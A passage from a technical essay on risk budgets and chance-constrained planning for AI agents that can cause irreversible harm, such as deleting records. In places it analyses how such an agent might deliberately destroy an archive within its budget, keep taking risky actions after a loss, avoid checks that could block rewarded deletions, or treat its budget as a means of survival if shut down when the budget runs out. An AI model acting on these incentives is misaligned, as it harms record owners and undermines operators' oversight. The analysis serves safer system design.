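For a million steps, this is about 3% if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. Reaching 1% would take 100 million steps if n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which is an unsolved problem.

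The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would cause harm in 2% of runs, an agent that imitates them perfectly will exceed a 1% budget. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a related guarantee for an idealised agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty suggests that pursuing reward is risky. For any harm event with a simple enough description, the agent's own policy will not cause it before a mentor does. The paper leaves to future work a version that a computer could run.

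Asking also takes time, whereas the mentor in the models of Plaut and colleagues answers before the agent has to act. Suppose an expert could copy the records from the failing disk with a 1% risk instead of the agent's 3%. If each hour of waiting adds 0.5%, the agent should wait only if the expert can start within about four hours. Otherwise, it should start copying immediately.

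## Where the probabilities come from and how they fail

Soft suppression, shields and chance-constrained planning all need a probability of harm for each action. In the hundred tasks, the agent knew these numbers. A real agent has to estimate whether it can undo an action and how likely the action is to cause the harm event.

### Estimating whether an action can be undone

One source of evidence is the order in which things happen. In recordings of a kitchen, an egg is whole before it is broken, never the other way round. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn this observation into a score. For two states x and y that occur in the same run, let ψ(x, y) be the probability that y comes after x. A neural network learns to predict ψ by putting pairs of events from past runs in chronological order, so nobody has to label the data. The score of action a in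 state s is

$$\bar{\varphi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \psi(s', s),$$

which measures how often the old state s comes after the new state s′. A score near 0.5 means that the two states occur in either order, so the agent can probably undo the action. A score near zero means that past runs hardly ever got back to s. The agent can reject actions that score below a threshold, or receive a penalty for them during training.

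Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the chance of returning to s under the policy that produced the data. A very low score therefore shows that this policy rarely returned, but another policy might do so easily. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses among ten actions uniformly at random, and that undoing a certain action takes three particular moves in a row. The agent makes those moves straight away in only 0.1% of cases, so the guaranteed minimum score is 0.0005, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

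In simple simulations, agents that used the method to reject low-scoring actions learned to balance a pole without dropping it and to cross a park without damaging the grass, even with no reward. But the score measures permanence, not harm. If every action adds a line to a log file, every action looks irreversible because no earlier state recurs.

The opposite error is more dangerous. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) give the example of an object that has fallen to the floor, out of a robot's reach. It lies still, so each moment looks like the next, and the order of events contains no sign that the robot is stuck. The fall itself may still get a low score, but only if the training data included similar falls. Shaik and Venkataraman instead save a simulator's state, search for a way back, and restore the saved state. If the search succeeds, the state is certainly recoverable.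 If it fails, it may have missed a way back, so the method errs on the side of caution. The method requires a simulator that is accurate about everything that matters for recovery.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, directly track whether the agent gets back to its previous state within K steps of each action, and keep a running average for each state and action. The method penalises actions with a low average. A rollback rule also puts the agent back where it was if an action turns out much worse than expected. In a grid world beside a cliff, the agent fell 0.004 times per episode, compared with 2.2 times under ordinary learning. In a taxi game, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs went down from 110 per episode to 0.07.

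Rollback produced these gains, not the estimate of reversibility. When Sorstkins and colleagues tested the penalty alone, the agent fell 2.4 times per episode, slightly more often than under ordinary learning. Rollback also assumes that actions can be undone, while a risk budget is meant for actions that can't be. In the hundred tasks, rollback would mean restoring the deleted records, which requires the copy that the quick action skips. Shaik and Venkataraman tested this method, along with others for learning safely or without resets, in a simulation where a force field could trap the agent permanently. With all of these methods, the agent got stuck more often as the field grew. With one that planned using a learned model, the agent eventually found a way to cross the field at speed, but it still got stuck while learning.

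Another option is to ask people, as in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), where an agent learns from human labels which states it can't get out of and requests help when it seems to be in one. Labelling every state would take far too long, but once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck for the rest of the run. A person can therefore find the first bad state by binary search, which takes about 15 labels for a run of 25,000 steps. In a maze, the agent needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In two tasks with a robot arm, it asked for help 80 and 124 times, or roughly once every 25,000 steps.

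Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses through errors in its estimates. If each future step counts 99% as much as the one before, an agent whose estimates are off by at most 0.001 in every state could lose up to about a fifth of the maximum total reward. The greater difficulty for irreversible harm is that nobody can label the states where the agent is stuck until it has got stuck. That is acceptable when a person can put a mug back on the table, but not when the agent has destroyed the only copy of some records.

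### How many trials a small probability needs

If an action causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that p is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence, there must be enough trials that a higher risk would have produced at least one harm 95% of the time:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000.$$

Supporting a risk of p takes about 3/p trials without harm. The quick actions with a 0.1% risk need about 3,000 such trials, and those with a 2% risk need about 150. If one trial ends in harm, supporting a risk of 0.0001 takes about 47,400 trials instead of 30,000. The trials have to use copies or a simulator, because otherwise they could cause the harm they are meant to measure.

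A small risk is easy to understate tenfold. For example, if an agent has made 3,000 deletions without an error, that record supports a risk estimate of 0.001 per deletion, but not 0.0001.

Testing whole runs can require less testing overall. About 300 runs without harm are enough to support a claim that the risk per run is at most 1%, no matter how failures at different steps depend on each other. With the best plan for the hundred tasks, these runs would contain about 24,500 quick actions. But the result applies only to that plan and that mix of tasks, and a planner that compares thousands of plans can't test each one 300 times.

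### Learning a model that is good enough to plan with

In their September 2026 paper, Lu and Yi show how to avoid testing each policy separately. Their algorithm samples what happens after every action in every state and finds all transition probabilities that fit the samples reasonably well. It then works backwards from the end of the run, always assuming the worst of these probabilities, to get an upper bound on the chance that the total cost will exceed its limit. With high probability, the bounds hold for all policies at once, so the algorithm can safely pick a policy after looking at the data.

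Suppose there are S states and A actions, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2} + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The first term covers the samples needed to get within ε of the best reward, and the second covers those needed to verify safety near the limit. The algorithm is compared only with policies whose risk is below the permitted level by at least a safety margin, ρ. If the limit is 1% and ρ is 0.5 percentage points, the algorithm should do about as well as the best policy with a 0.5% risk. Matching policies with a 0.9% risk requires a ρ of 0.1 points, which makes the second term 25 times larger. If the reward only has to be within 1% of its maximum possible value, the second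 term is then 100 times the first. Lu and Yi prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns from such samples can do substantially better.

The theorem assumes that the learner can sample every action in every state, including the harmful ones, so in practice it needs a simulator. The learner must also know the costs and a fixed limit on how many states can follow any action, and it must have a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the safety test. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver would be fast. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved, and more data might still reveal an acceptable policy.

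In a test, the algorithm controlled a battery in a simulated power grid, with a 15% limit on the probability of severe overload. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. A method that limited expected cost returned no policy even with 10,000 samples. A 1% limit would leave much less room for a margin.

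### Learning while acting

An agent without a simulator has to learn the probabilities as it acts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) describes a shield for this situation. The shield's designers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The method counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and estimates a range for each probability. By default, it rebuilds the shield from these ranges every 1,000 episodes.

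Suppose the data suggest that an action has a 10% to 30% chance of causing harm, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but the estimated range is very wide for an action the agent has never tried. If the shield blocks the action for that reason, the agent never collects the data that could show it to be safe.

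To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues have the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of its decisions. When they limited these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five simulations.

With the default settings, the shield greatly reduced unsafe outcomes in some simulations. In one with a choice between two roads, the unshielded agent took the more rewarding road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. This never happened with the adaptive shield when it looked at least 100 steps ahead, but at 75 steps or fewer it allowed the dangerous road. In a simulation with a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive one. With a shield that used the exact probabilities, the agent crashed at a similar rate, 4.5%, but earned more than twice as much reward.

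Robust shields were not always safer. In an aircraft simulation, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, although the shield was supposed to keep the risk below 5%. The agent had found a fairly risky route early on and flown it often, so the estimated range for that route was narrow. Safer routes looked worse because the agent had hardly tried them, which left their ranges wide.

Random exploration is hard to justify when the harm is irreversible. Choosing at random 5% of the time would mean taking the quick action in 2.5% of the hundred tasks, regardless of the shield. This would add only about 0.17 percentage points of risk per run, but it would also yield only two trials of the safest quick actions per run. If this were the only source of data, collecting 30,000 trials would take 15,000 runs and destroy records about 25 times.

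### Bounding harm with plausible hypotheses

The alternative to risky exploration is to reason cautiously from existing data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is right. Averaging their predictions can understate the danger if the member with the right theory is in the minority. Using the most pessimistic prediction is always safe, but it may rule out every action. The paper's rule uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

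The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. If $P_n$ is the current probability of the theory in place n, that theory counts as plausible if

$$P_n \ge \alpha\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n).$$

A smaller α keeps more theories in the plausible set. Suppose one theory about a deletion tool has a probability of 90% and predicts a risk of 0.01%, a second has a probability of 9.9% and predicts 0.1%, and a third has a probability of 0.1% and predicts 5%. The average prediction is about 0.024%. With α = 0.05, the set contains the first two theories and the bound is 0.1%. With α = 0.0001, it contains all three and the bound is 5%.

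Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays within the bound at all times, as long as the true theory is on the list and α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's choices affect what it observes. A simpler rule for independent data uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The bound from this rule eventually holds, but the theorem gives no figure for how much data that takes.

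An agent must count δ toward its risk budget, because the bounds may fail with that probability. With a total budget of 1%, it could set δ to 0.5% and leave the other 0.5% for actions. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a thousand, α would then have to be below 0.000005, and at that level very far-fetched theories can determine the bound.

The experiment used a game with ten actions of unknown average reward. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, but ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible theories, one of which was correct. Each setting was tested for 10,000 episodes. With α near zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it allowed too many actions, and usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. In between, it did about as well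 as averaging the theories. Even a check that used the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions when its limit was 10% per step, since 25 steps at 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The theorem is more useful for showing what a guarantee requires than as a working method. Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including computing the probabilities of realistic theories, correcting for errors in that computation and limiting overcaution. The theorem also requires the true theory to be among those considered, and nobody can check that for the real world.

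### Estimates that are right only on average

An estimate can be accurate on average for a group of actions but wrong for those the agent takes. In Wang's example, half of the candidate actions have no risk and half have a risk of 2r. A monitor that can't distinguish them assigns r to each, which is correct on average. But if the agent has other information that leads it to choose actions from the risky half, their risk is 2r, twice the estimate.

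This can happen without any intent to take risks. The riskier deletions might be of large, tangled databases, which are also the ones most worth clearing. If the agent took 80 actions, each with an estimated risk of 0.01% but a true risk of about 0.02%, it would deduct 0.8% from its budget while running a total risk of about 1.6%. This is why Wang's escrow theorem requires each deduction to be right given everything known when the agent acts. She suggests calibrating monitors on the actions that agents select in actual use, but warns that a change in conditions or a deliberate attack could still make the estimates wrong.

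Planners create a similar problem by looking for actions with low estimated risk. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 0.1%, and the estimates are equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%. The estimates are right on average, but a planner with a 1% budget will choose 20 actions estimated at 0.05%. Their combined true risk is about 2%. The better a planner is at finding actions with low estimates, the more it will favor actions whose risk is underestimated.

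### If every probability is ten times too low

Suppose the true risks in the hundred tasks are unchanged, but the agent estimates each at a tenth of its true value. The table compares the results with those for correct estimates. As before, the agent with soft suppression initially prefers the quick action 90% of the time.

| Method | Gain, correct estimates | Chance of harm | Gain, estimates ten times too low | Chance of harm |
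|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft suppression, weight 1 − p | 90.0 | 5.79% | 90.0 | 5.80% |
| Soft suppression, weight exp(−3,800p) | 71.8 | 0.99% | 87.2 | 2.26% |
| Zero-tolerance shield | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Shield with a limit of 0.01% per action | 80 | 0.8% | 98 | 2.6% |
| Planner with a 1% budget | 82 | 1.0% | 100 | 6.4% |

The planner does worst because it estimates the total risk of all 100 quick actions at 0.66% and so takes every one. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, it would choose 820 quick actions, and the true risk would rise to 9.5%, nearly ten times its budget.

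Soft suppression with steep weights degrades more gently because the two worst actions remain very unlikely even when their estimated risk is only 0.2%. The version with milder weights hardly changes, but only because it relied little on the estimates. The zero-tolerance shield is unaffected because it doesn't use probabilities.

A safety factor can protect a planner against underestimated risks. An operator who suspects that the risk estimates may be ten times too low can cut the budget from 1% to 0.1%. If the suspicion is right, the planner again takes the best 82 quick actions, with a true risk of 1%. This works because an error that scales every estimate equally leaves their order unchanged. If the original estimates were right, however, the smaller budget allows only 10 quick actions, and the planner gives up 72 of the 82 units.

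A safety factor of that size doesn't help if the errors are uneven. Suppose the agent mistakes the two worst tasks for ordinary ones with a 0.01% risk and has the other probabilities right. A planner with a 1% budget then takes both, along with 81 others, and the chance of harm is 4.8%. Cutting the budget to 0.1% leaves room for ten of the 82 tasks that now look equally safe, and nothing stops the planner from including the two worst. A zero-tolerance shield would still block them, unless its model left out the possibility of harm altogether. In that case it would allow both, and the chance of harm would be 4%.

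## Whether a ceiling on probability is the right aim

Even an agent that knows every probability exactly can behave strangely if it tries only to maximize gain while keeping the chance of harm within a risk budget. Critics in operations research have raised this objection since the 1970s. The main rival standard assigns a penalty to harm instead of limiting its probability.

### Giving harm a price

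Expected utility theory assigns a number to every outcome and recommends the policy with the highest average. In the simplest version for irreversible harm, the harm event costs h units, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] - h \Pr(\text{harm}).$$

The formula looks like the one planners use to compute a chance-constrained policy. Planners choose the penalty on risk to meet a given ceiling, whereas here the penalty is somebody's judgement of how bad the harm is, and the total risk follows from it.

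Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms must choose as if they were maximising a probability-weighted average of utility. One of the axioms, continuity, rules out infinitely bad outcomes, so a large enough gain can justify a small enough chance of any harm. A 1% ceiling on the probability of harm violates this axiom because no gain can justify exceeding it. The planner would refuse a plan with a 1.001% risk that gains a million units, yet it would raise the risk from zero to 1% for a thousandth of a unit, because it gives no weight to risk below the ceiling.

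In the hundred tasks, an agent that counts the harm as a loss of 2,000 units takes a quick action only if 2,000 times the action's estimated risk is less than the 1 unit gained. It therefore takes the 80 safest quick actions, with a 0.8% chance of harm. If its estimates are all ten times too low, it takes 98 and the chance of harm rises to 2.6%, which is still lower than the 6.4% that the planner with a 1% budget reaches under the same error.

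A budget also implies a price, whether or not anyone intended one. The planner with a 1% budget takes two quick actions that each gain 1 unit for a 0.1% risk, so it acts as if the harm cost at most about 1,000 units. It also declines 16 identical actions, as if the harm cost at least that much. This implied price is the budget's shadow price, and it depends heavily on the size of the budget:

| Risk budget in the hundred tasks | Risk of the last quick action taken | Implied price of the harm |
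|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | 0.01% | about 10,000 units |
| From 0.8% to 2.6% | 0.1% | about 1,000 units |
| From 2.6% to 6.4% | 2% | about 50 units |

Someone who finds a 3% budget reasonable for this job should ask whether the records are worth only 50 units. Shadow prices can also be compared between agents. If one agent has a shadow price of 1,000 and another has 50, moving 0.1 percentage points of budget from the second to the first gains 1 unit and loses 0.05, without raising the total risk. Separate budgets of equal size usually waste some value in this way, which is an argument for a single budget shared across the whole fleet.

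*Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026), which studies recommendations to several self-interested agents, estimates the value of resolving an uncertainty by multiplying the constraint's shadow price by how much the uncertainty adds to the safety margin and by how often the recommendation comes up. Resolving an uncertainty that adds little to the margin is therefore worth little, even if the shadow price is high.

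### Using the budget on purpose

A chance constraint limits how often harm happens, but it doesn't distinguish accidental harm from deliberate harm. Suppose the agent with the hundred tasks also looks after an irreplaceable archive that costs 5,000 units to store, and the harm event includes losing it. The best plan within a 1% budget is to take the 80 safest quick actions and then deliberately destroy the archive with probability 0.2%. Destroying the archive with that probability saves 10 units on average, whereas two more quick actions with the same total risk would gain 2.

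Schmid and colleagues, whose exact method finds optimal policies under a ceiling on the probability of failure, call such policies "controversial" for many applications. When every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to break the constraint. In their simulation with the lowest-cost positions forbidden, the vehicle's cost was 4,122 with a required safety of 60% and 1,522 with a required safety of 10%. Staying below the permitted probability of failure had no benefit in the optimization, because each failure let the vehicle enter the lowest-cost positions.

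The behaviour after a failure is worse, as with the vehicle that carried on through the forbidden area. If the first deletion in the hundred tasks goes wrong and the agent notices, the constraint no longer restrains it, and its best plan is to take every remaining quick action, including the two with a 2% risk. The chance of a further loss is then about 6.4%.

Schmid and colleagues say the formulation suits problems where the system returns to its starting state after each run, the runs repeat indefinitely, and the constraint no longer matters once broken. Irreversible harm violates the first condition almost by definition, since an archive destroyed in one run is still missing in the next.

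One fix is to apply a penalty at every unsafe step instead of once per run, and this did get the vehicle out of the forbidden area. In the fishery test, however, the policy with repeated penalties protected the stock until near the end and then drove it to collapse, since few periods remained in which penalties could apply. Schmid and colleagues conclude that repeated penalties also do not necessarily produce meaningful behaviour. To prevent the final collapse, the planner would have to assign some value to the fish left at the end.

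A simpler remedy for the hundred tasks is for the operator to require the slow action in every task after a loss. Losses happen in less than 1% of runs, so this rule gives up less than 1 unit on average. Limiting the risk of any single action, as well as the total risk, would also exclude the lottery over the archive, because deliberate destruction has a risk of 100% when the agent does it. Both rules rest on a judgement separate from the chance constraint, that a risk budget meant for accidents should not allow deliberate harm.

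Maximizing expected utility does not rule out deliberate harm either. If the penalty for destroying the archive is 2,000 units, the agent would destroy it every time to save 5,000, but with a penalty of 10,000 it would never do so. An explicit penalty at least lets anyone who objects to the destruction dispute the number that led to it.

### Small and large harms

A ceiling on the probability of "losing records" treats losing one customer's old invoices the same as losing all of a company's records. Suppose an agent has 100 deletions to make, and each one that goes wrong loses a database. If it uses a separate tool for each deletion, each has an independent 0.01% risk, so the chance of at least one loss is 0.995%. If it uses one shared tool, there is a 0.9% chance that all 100 go wrong together. A 1% ceiling would allow both methods, and a 0.95% ceiling would allow only the shared tool, even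 though the expected number of lost databases is 0.9 with the shared tool and 0.01 with separate ones.

The usual reply is to set several ceilings. The operator might allow a 1% chance of any loss but only a 0.01% chance of losing ten or more databases, much as the passengers in Ono and colleagues' example accept a far smaller chance of a storm than of a missed goal. This rules out the shared tool. But it also creates thresholds that a planner will exploit, because losing nine databases counts the same as losing one. Conditional value at risk avoids these thresholds but needs a scale of severity, as does expected utility. An operator who can't say whether ten losses are ten times or a hundred times as bad as one may find two or three ceilings easier to defend than a full scale.

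### When free information hurts

Free information should never make someone worse off if they can ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example where this fails for a chance-constrained decision maker. The expected value of sample information (imperfect evidence) was negative, and the expected value of perfect information was even lower.

A single deletion can reproduce the pattern. Suppose a tool has a 1% chance of being faulty, a faulty tool always destroys the records, and the quick deletion gains 1 unit. A 1% ceiling allows the deletion, so the agent gains that unit.

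Now give the agent a free test that always detects a fault. In 1% of cases it learns that the tool is faulty and has to use the slow method, so its average gain falls to 0.99. A weaker test that detects half of all faults and never gives a false alarm lowers the average gain to 0.995. The values of the two tests are

$$0 \;>\; \underbrace{-0.005}_{\text{weaker test}} \;>\; \underbrace{-0.01}_{\text{perfect test}}.$$

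In this example, the agent gives up only a hundredth of a unit and avoids every case in which it would have caused harm. The test looks bad only because the gain leaves the harm out. But the same mechanism can produce a serious loss. Suppose an action gains 100 units with a 0.9% risk of harm, and a free check is equally likely to revise the risk to 0.5% or to 1.3%. With the check, the agent acts only half of the time, because 1.3% exceeds the ceiling. Its average gain falls to 50 units, and the chance of harm falls from 0.9% to 0.25%. The agent gives up 50 units to avoid 0.65 percentage points of risk, or about 7,700 units per harm avoided. If the harm is less bad than losing 7,700 units, the agent would do better without the check.

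Applying the ceiling afresh after the test makes information harmful. Applying it to the whole plan before the test avoids this, because ignoring the test is then one of the permitted plans, so the test cannot lower the gain. But with the 1% ceiling, the best plan is to ignore the test, which brings back deliberate violation. Even after learning that the tool is certain to destroy the records, the agent deletes them to gain 1 unit, and the ceiling permits this because the plan's overall risk was 1%.

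An agent that counts the harm as a loss of 50 units has neither problem. Without the test, the deletion has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units. With the perfect test, the agent uses the slow method whenever the tool is faulty, which raises the expected value to 0.99 units, so the test is worth 0.49 units.

The dispute that followed in *Management Science* lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975) that Blau had only sketched his wider objections. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) compared chance constraints with recourse models, which specify what the decision maker will do after a failure and what that will cost. It judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in their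 *Response* (1983) that the critics had analysed their own example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson called that point tangential in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984). Recourse models are less useful for irreversible harm than for a missed delivery, because there is no repair to include in the model and the modeller must still put a price on the loss itself.

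The other defence was to show that a chance constraint is equivalent to a utility function. In *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986), LaValle considered problems with a finite number of options in which the plan with the highest expected gain could fail to meet the constrained goal. He proved that no single utility function reproduces the constrained choices in these problems at every level of the ceiling. The hundred tasks meet his condition, since the plan with the highest gain can destroy records, and the changing prices in the table above illustrate the difficulty.

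*Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) used a utility function to calculate the value of information for chance-constrained problems and found no anomaly. LaValle (1987), in his *Response*, objected that this utility problem was not equivalent to the constrained one and so did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan (1987), also in a *Response*, offered a counterexample to LaValle's argument. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint. LaValle seems to have been right about the main point, because the single deletion shows that the anomaly is real if the ceiling applies after the evidence comes in, and calculations for a different problem can't remove it.

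Similarly, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information can have negative value for an agent that uses the most pessimistic of several plausible probabilities, but only if the agent must act on what it learns.

### Paying not to know

The incentive to avoid information matters most when the person who runs the risk also decides whether to investigate it. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) studies a manager who must repair a structure if its probability of failure exceeds a legal threshold.

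Suppose a repair costs 100,000 dollars and a failure would cost the manager 1 million. Without a legal requirement, she would repair only if the chance of failure were above 10%. The law requires a repair above 3%, because a failure would also harm other people. If her estimate is just below 3%, she can skip the repair and expect to lose about 30,000 dollars. If it is just above, she has to spend 100,000. Now suppose her estimate is just below 3%, and an inspection would reveal almost nothing but is equally likely to leave the estimate just above or just below 3%. The inspection would raise her expected cost by 35,000 dollars, half the difference between the two outcomes, so she would pay up to that much to prevent it. If her estimate were just above 3%, she would pay up to the same amount to have the inspection, since it might release her from the repair.

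That figure, 35% of the repair cost, matches the extreme case in the paper's example. The manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a more informative inspection. Pozzi and colleagues also describe an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance that they would contradict a computer model predicting success.

Their preferred remedy is to change what the manager pays. If she had to bear the full social cost of a failure, her own best threshold would be 3%, the legal threshold would be redundant, and information could no longer hurt her. A charge proportional to the probability of failure could have the same effect. Society could also subsidise or require inspections.

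An agent with a risk budget is in the manager's position if it chooses its own checks. If verifying a backup can only reveal a risk that blocks a deletion that would increase the agent's reward, training on reward will tend to discourage verification. The operator can avoid this by making the checks compulsory and running them in software the agent doesn't control.

### Plans that fail their own test midway

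Haviv (1996), in *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, constructed an example in which the only optimal constrained policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the rest of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Haviv's constraint applied to long-run averages in a process that can settle into one of several separate groups of states. Part of the optimal plan was justified only by what would have happened in a group the agent never entered.

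A coin toss produces the same effect with a risk budget. Suppose the toss decides whether a job goes ahead, and the agent can do the job in one of two ways:

| Method | Chance of harm if the job goes ahead | Gain if the job goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9% | 5 |
| Fast | 1.5% | 10 |

Before the toss, the fast method has a 0.75% risk of harm, so a 1% ceiling allows it, and it has the higher expected gain. If the toss favours the job, that risk rises to 1.5%. A planner that applies the same ceiling again then abandons its plan and switches to the careful method, although it has learned nothing new about either method. This switch also violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which says that a toss deciding whether either option goes ahead should not change which one is better. An agent that instead assigns a fixed penalty to the harm prefers the fast method both before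 and after the toss, if the penalty is less than about 833 units.

The natural reply is to have the agent keep a separate risk allowance for each branch, as in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. If the allowance is 2% when the job goes ahead and zero when it doesn't, the agent can use the fast method without contradiction. Haviv's solution was to constrain each path instead of the average over paths. Here, that would require the careful method and halve the expected gain from 5 to 2.5.

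Which reply is better depends on what the owner of the records was promised. If the owner accepted a 1% risk before the toss, the fast method is consistent with that agreement. If the operator tells owners that no job carries a risk above 1%, an owner whose job goes ahead has been misled. The low average risk doesn't change this, because the average includes jobs that never happened.

### Two permitted acts that make a forbidden pair

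Moral philosophy also has a problem with thresholds. Under some moral theories, it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. But people are rarely certain who is innocent, so these theories need a limit on the acceptable risk of killing an innocent person.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that no threshold works. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may intend the deaths, or he may be innocent. Suppose the theory permits the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and here it is 4%. Now add a second skier, who threatens ten other people and is also innocent with an independent probability of 4%. Each shot is permissible. Yet the chance of killing at least one innocent person with the two shots is

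$$1 - 0.96^2 \approx 7.8\%,$$

so the pair is forbidden. The theory tells the agent that it may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not do both. A limit on each action has the same flaw when an agent makes two deletions that each have a 0.9% risk.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that duties of this kind are owed to individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless he is very probably guilty, and both shots respect that claim. Neither skier has a claim against the combined risk that at least one of them is innocent, so on this view shooting both is permissible if each shot is. The drawback is that total risk no longer matters. An agent who shot 100 such skiers would almost certainly kill an innocent person and would have done nothing wrong.

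A cumulative budget instead sets one limit for both shots combined, so with a ceiling of 5% the agent may take either shot but then has too little left for the other. This avoids contradiction because the first shot changes what is permissible next. But two agents facing identical skiers can then have different duties because one of them took a risk last week, and two agents with separate budgets may take one shot each even though neither may take both.

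Part of the difficulty now lies in choosing the period the budget covers. A daily budget allows both shots if midnight falls between them. If the budget covers a lifetime, it can eventually rule out risks that nobody would think it wrong to take.

The choice of what a risk budget covers isn't always arbitrary. A single archive can have one budget for its whole lifetime, and a budget per customer follows the reasoning of Aboodi and colleagues. But an operator with thousands of customers has no equally natural period over which to limit its total risk, so a budget for that total only moves Jackson and Smith's problem to the choice of period.

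Weighing an act's expected loss against its benefit avoids the problem if the second loss is no worse than the first, because two acts whose benefits each exceed their expected losses are then also worth doing together. But this approach gives up the idea the theory started from, that some acts are wrong whatever their benefit.

### Agents with little left to lose

Budgets of money or other resources can produce another kind of risk-taking. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose rewards and losses change its budget, and which must stop when the budget reaches zero. This is a version of the survival bandit, a repeated choice among gambles that ends if the agent is ruined. The agent can never lose more than it has left, so it ignores any damage beyond that amount.

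In one example, an AI assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant has only 10 points to lose, so its own average gains are 8 and 9, and it gives the detailed answer. A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not change its choice, because its loss would still be capped at 10.

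Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with little budget left tend to seek risk when the deadline is near. When the deadline is far off, these agents tend to become overcautious, because ruin would mean losing all later rewards. Agents with a large enough budget choose the action with the highest average reward.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models, now well behind the state of the art, on a small game. The player starts with 1 dollar and chooses each round between a sure dollar and a coin toss that wins or loses 10 dollars. With three rounds and best play after the first choice, the player can expect 6.88 dollars by tossing first and 6.50 by taking the sure dollar first. The three reasoning models all chose the toss when told to think as long as they needed, and the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning took the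 sure dollar. With ten rounds, all five models took the sure dollar. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

A risk budget, by contrast, is an allowance of probability that rewards can't refill. An agent that has used it up can still take safe actions. The agent also deducts the full risk of each action from the budget before taking it, so it can't make a desperate bet with more risk than the budget has left.

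Two similarities remain. Unused risk allowance is worthless after the deadline, so an optimal agent will use whatever is left on even a tiny gain, though it will never exceed the allowance. An agent that has already caused the harm event has nothing more to lose under the constraint, like a bankrupt gambler. An operator who shuts agents down when their risk budget runs out would add a third similarity, because the agents would have a reason to treat the budget as a means of survival.

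### The case for a ceiling

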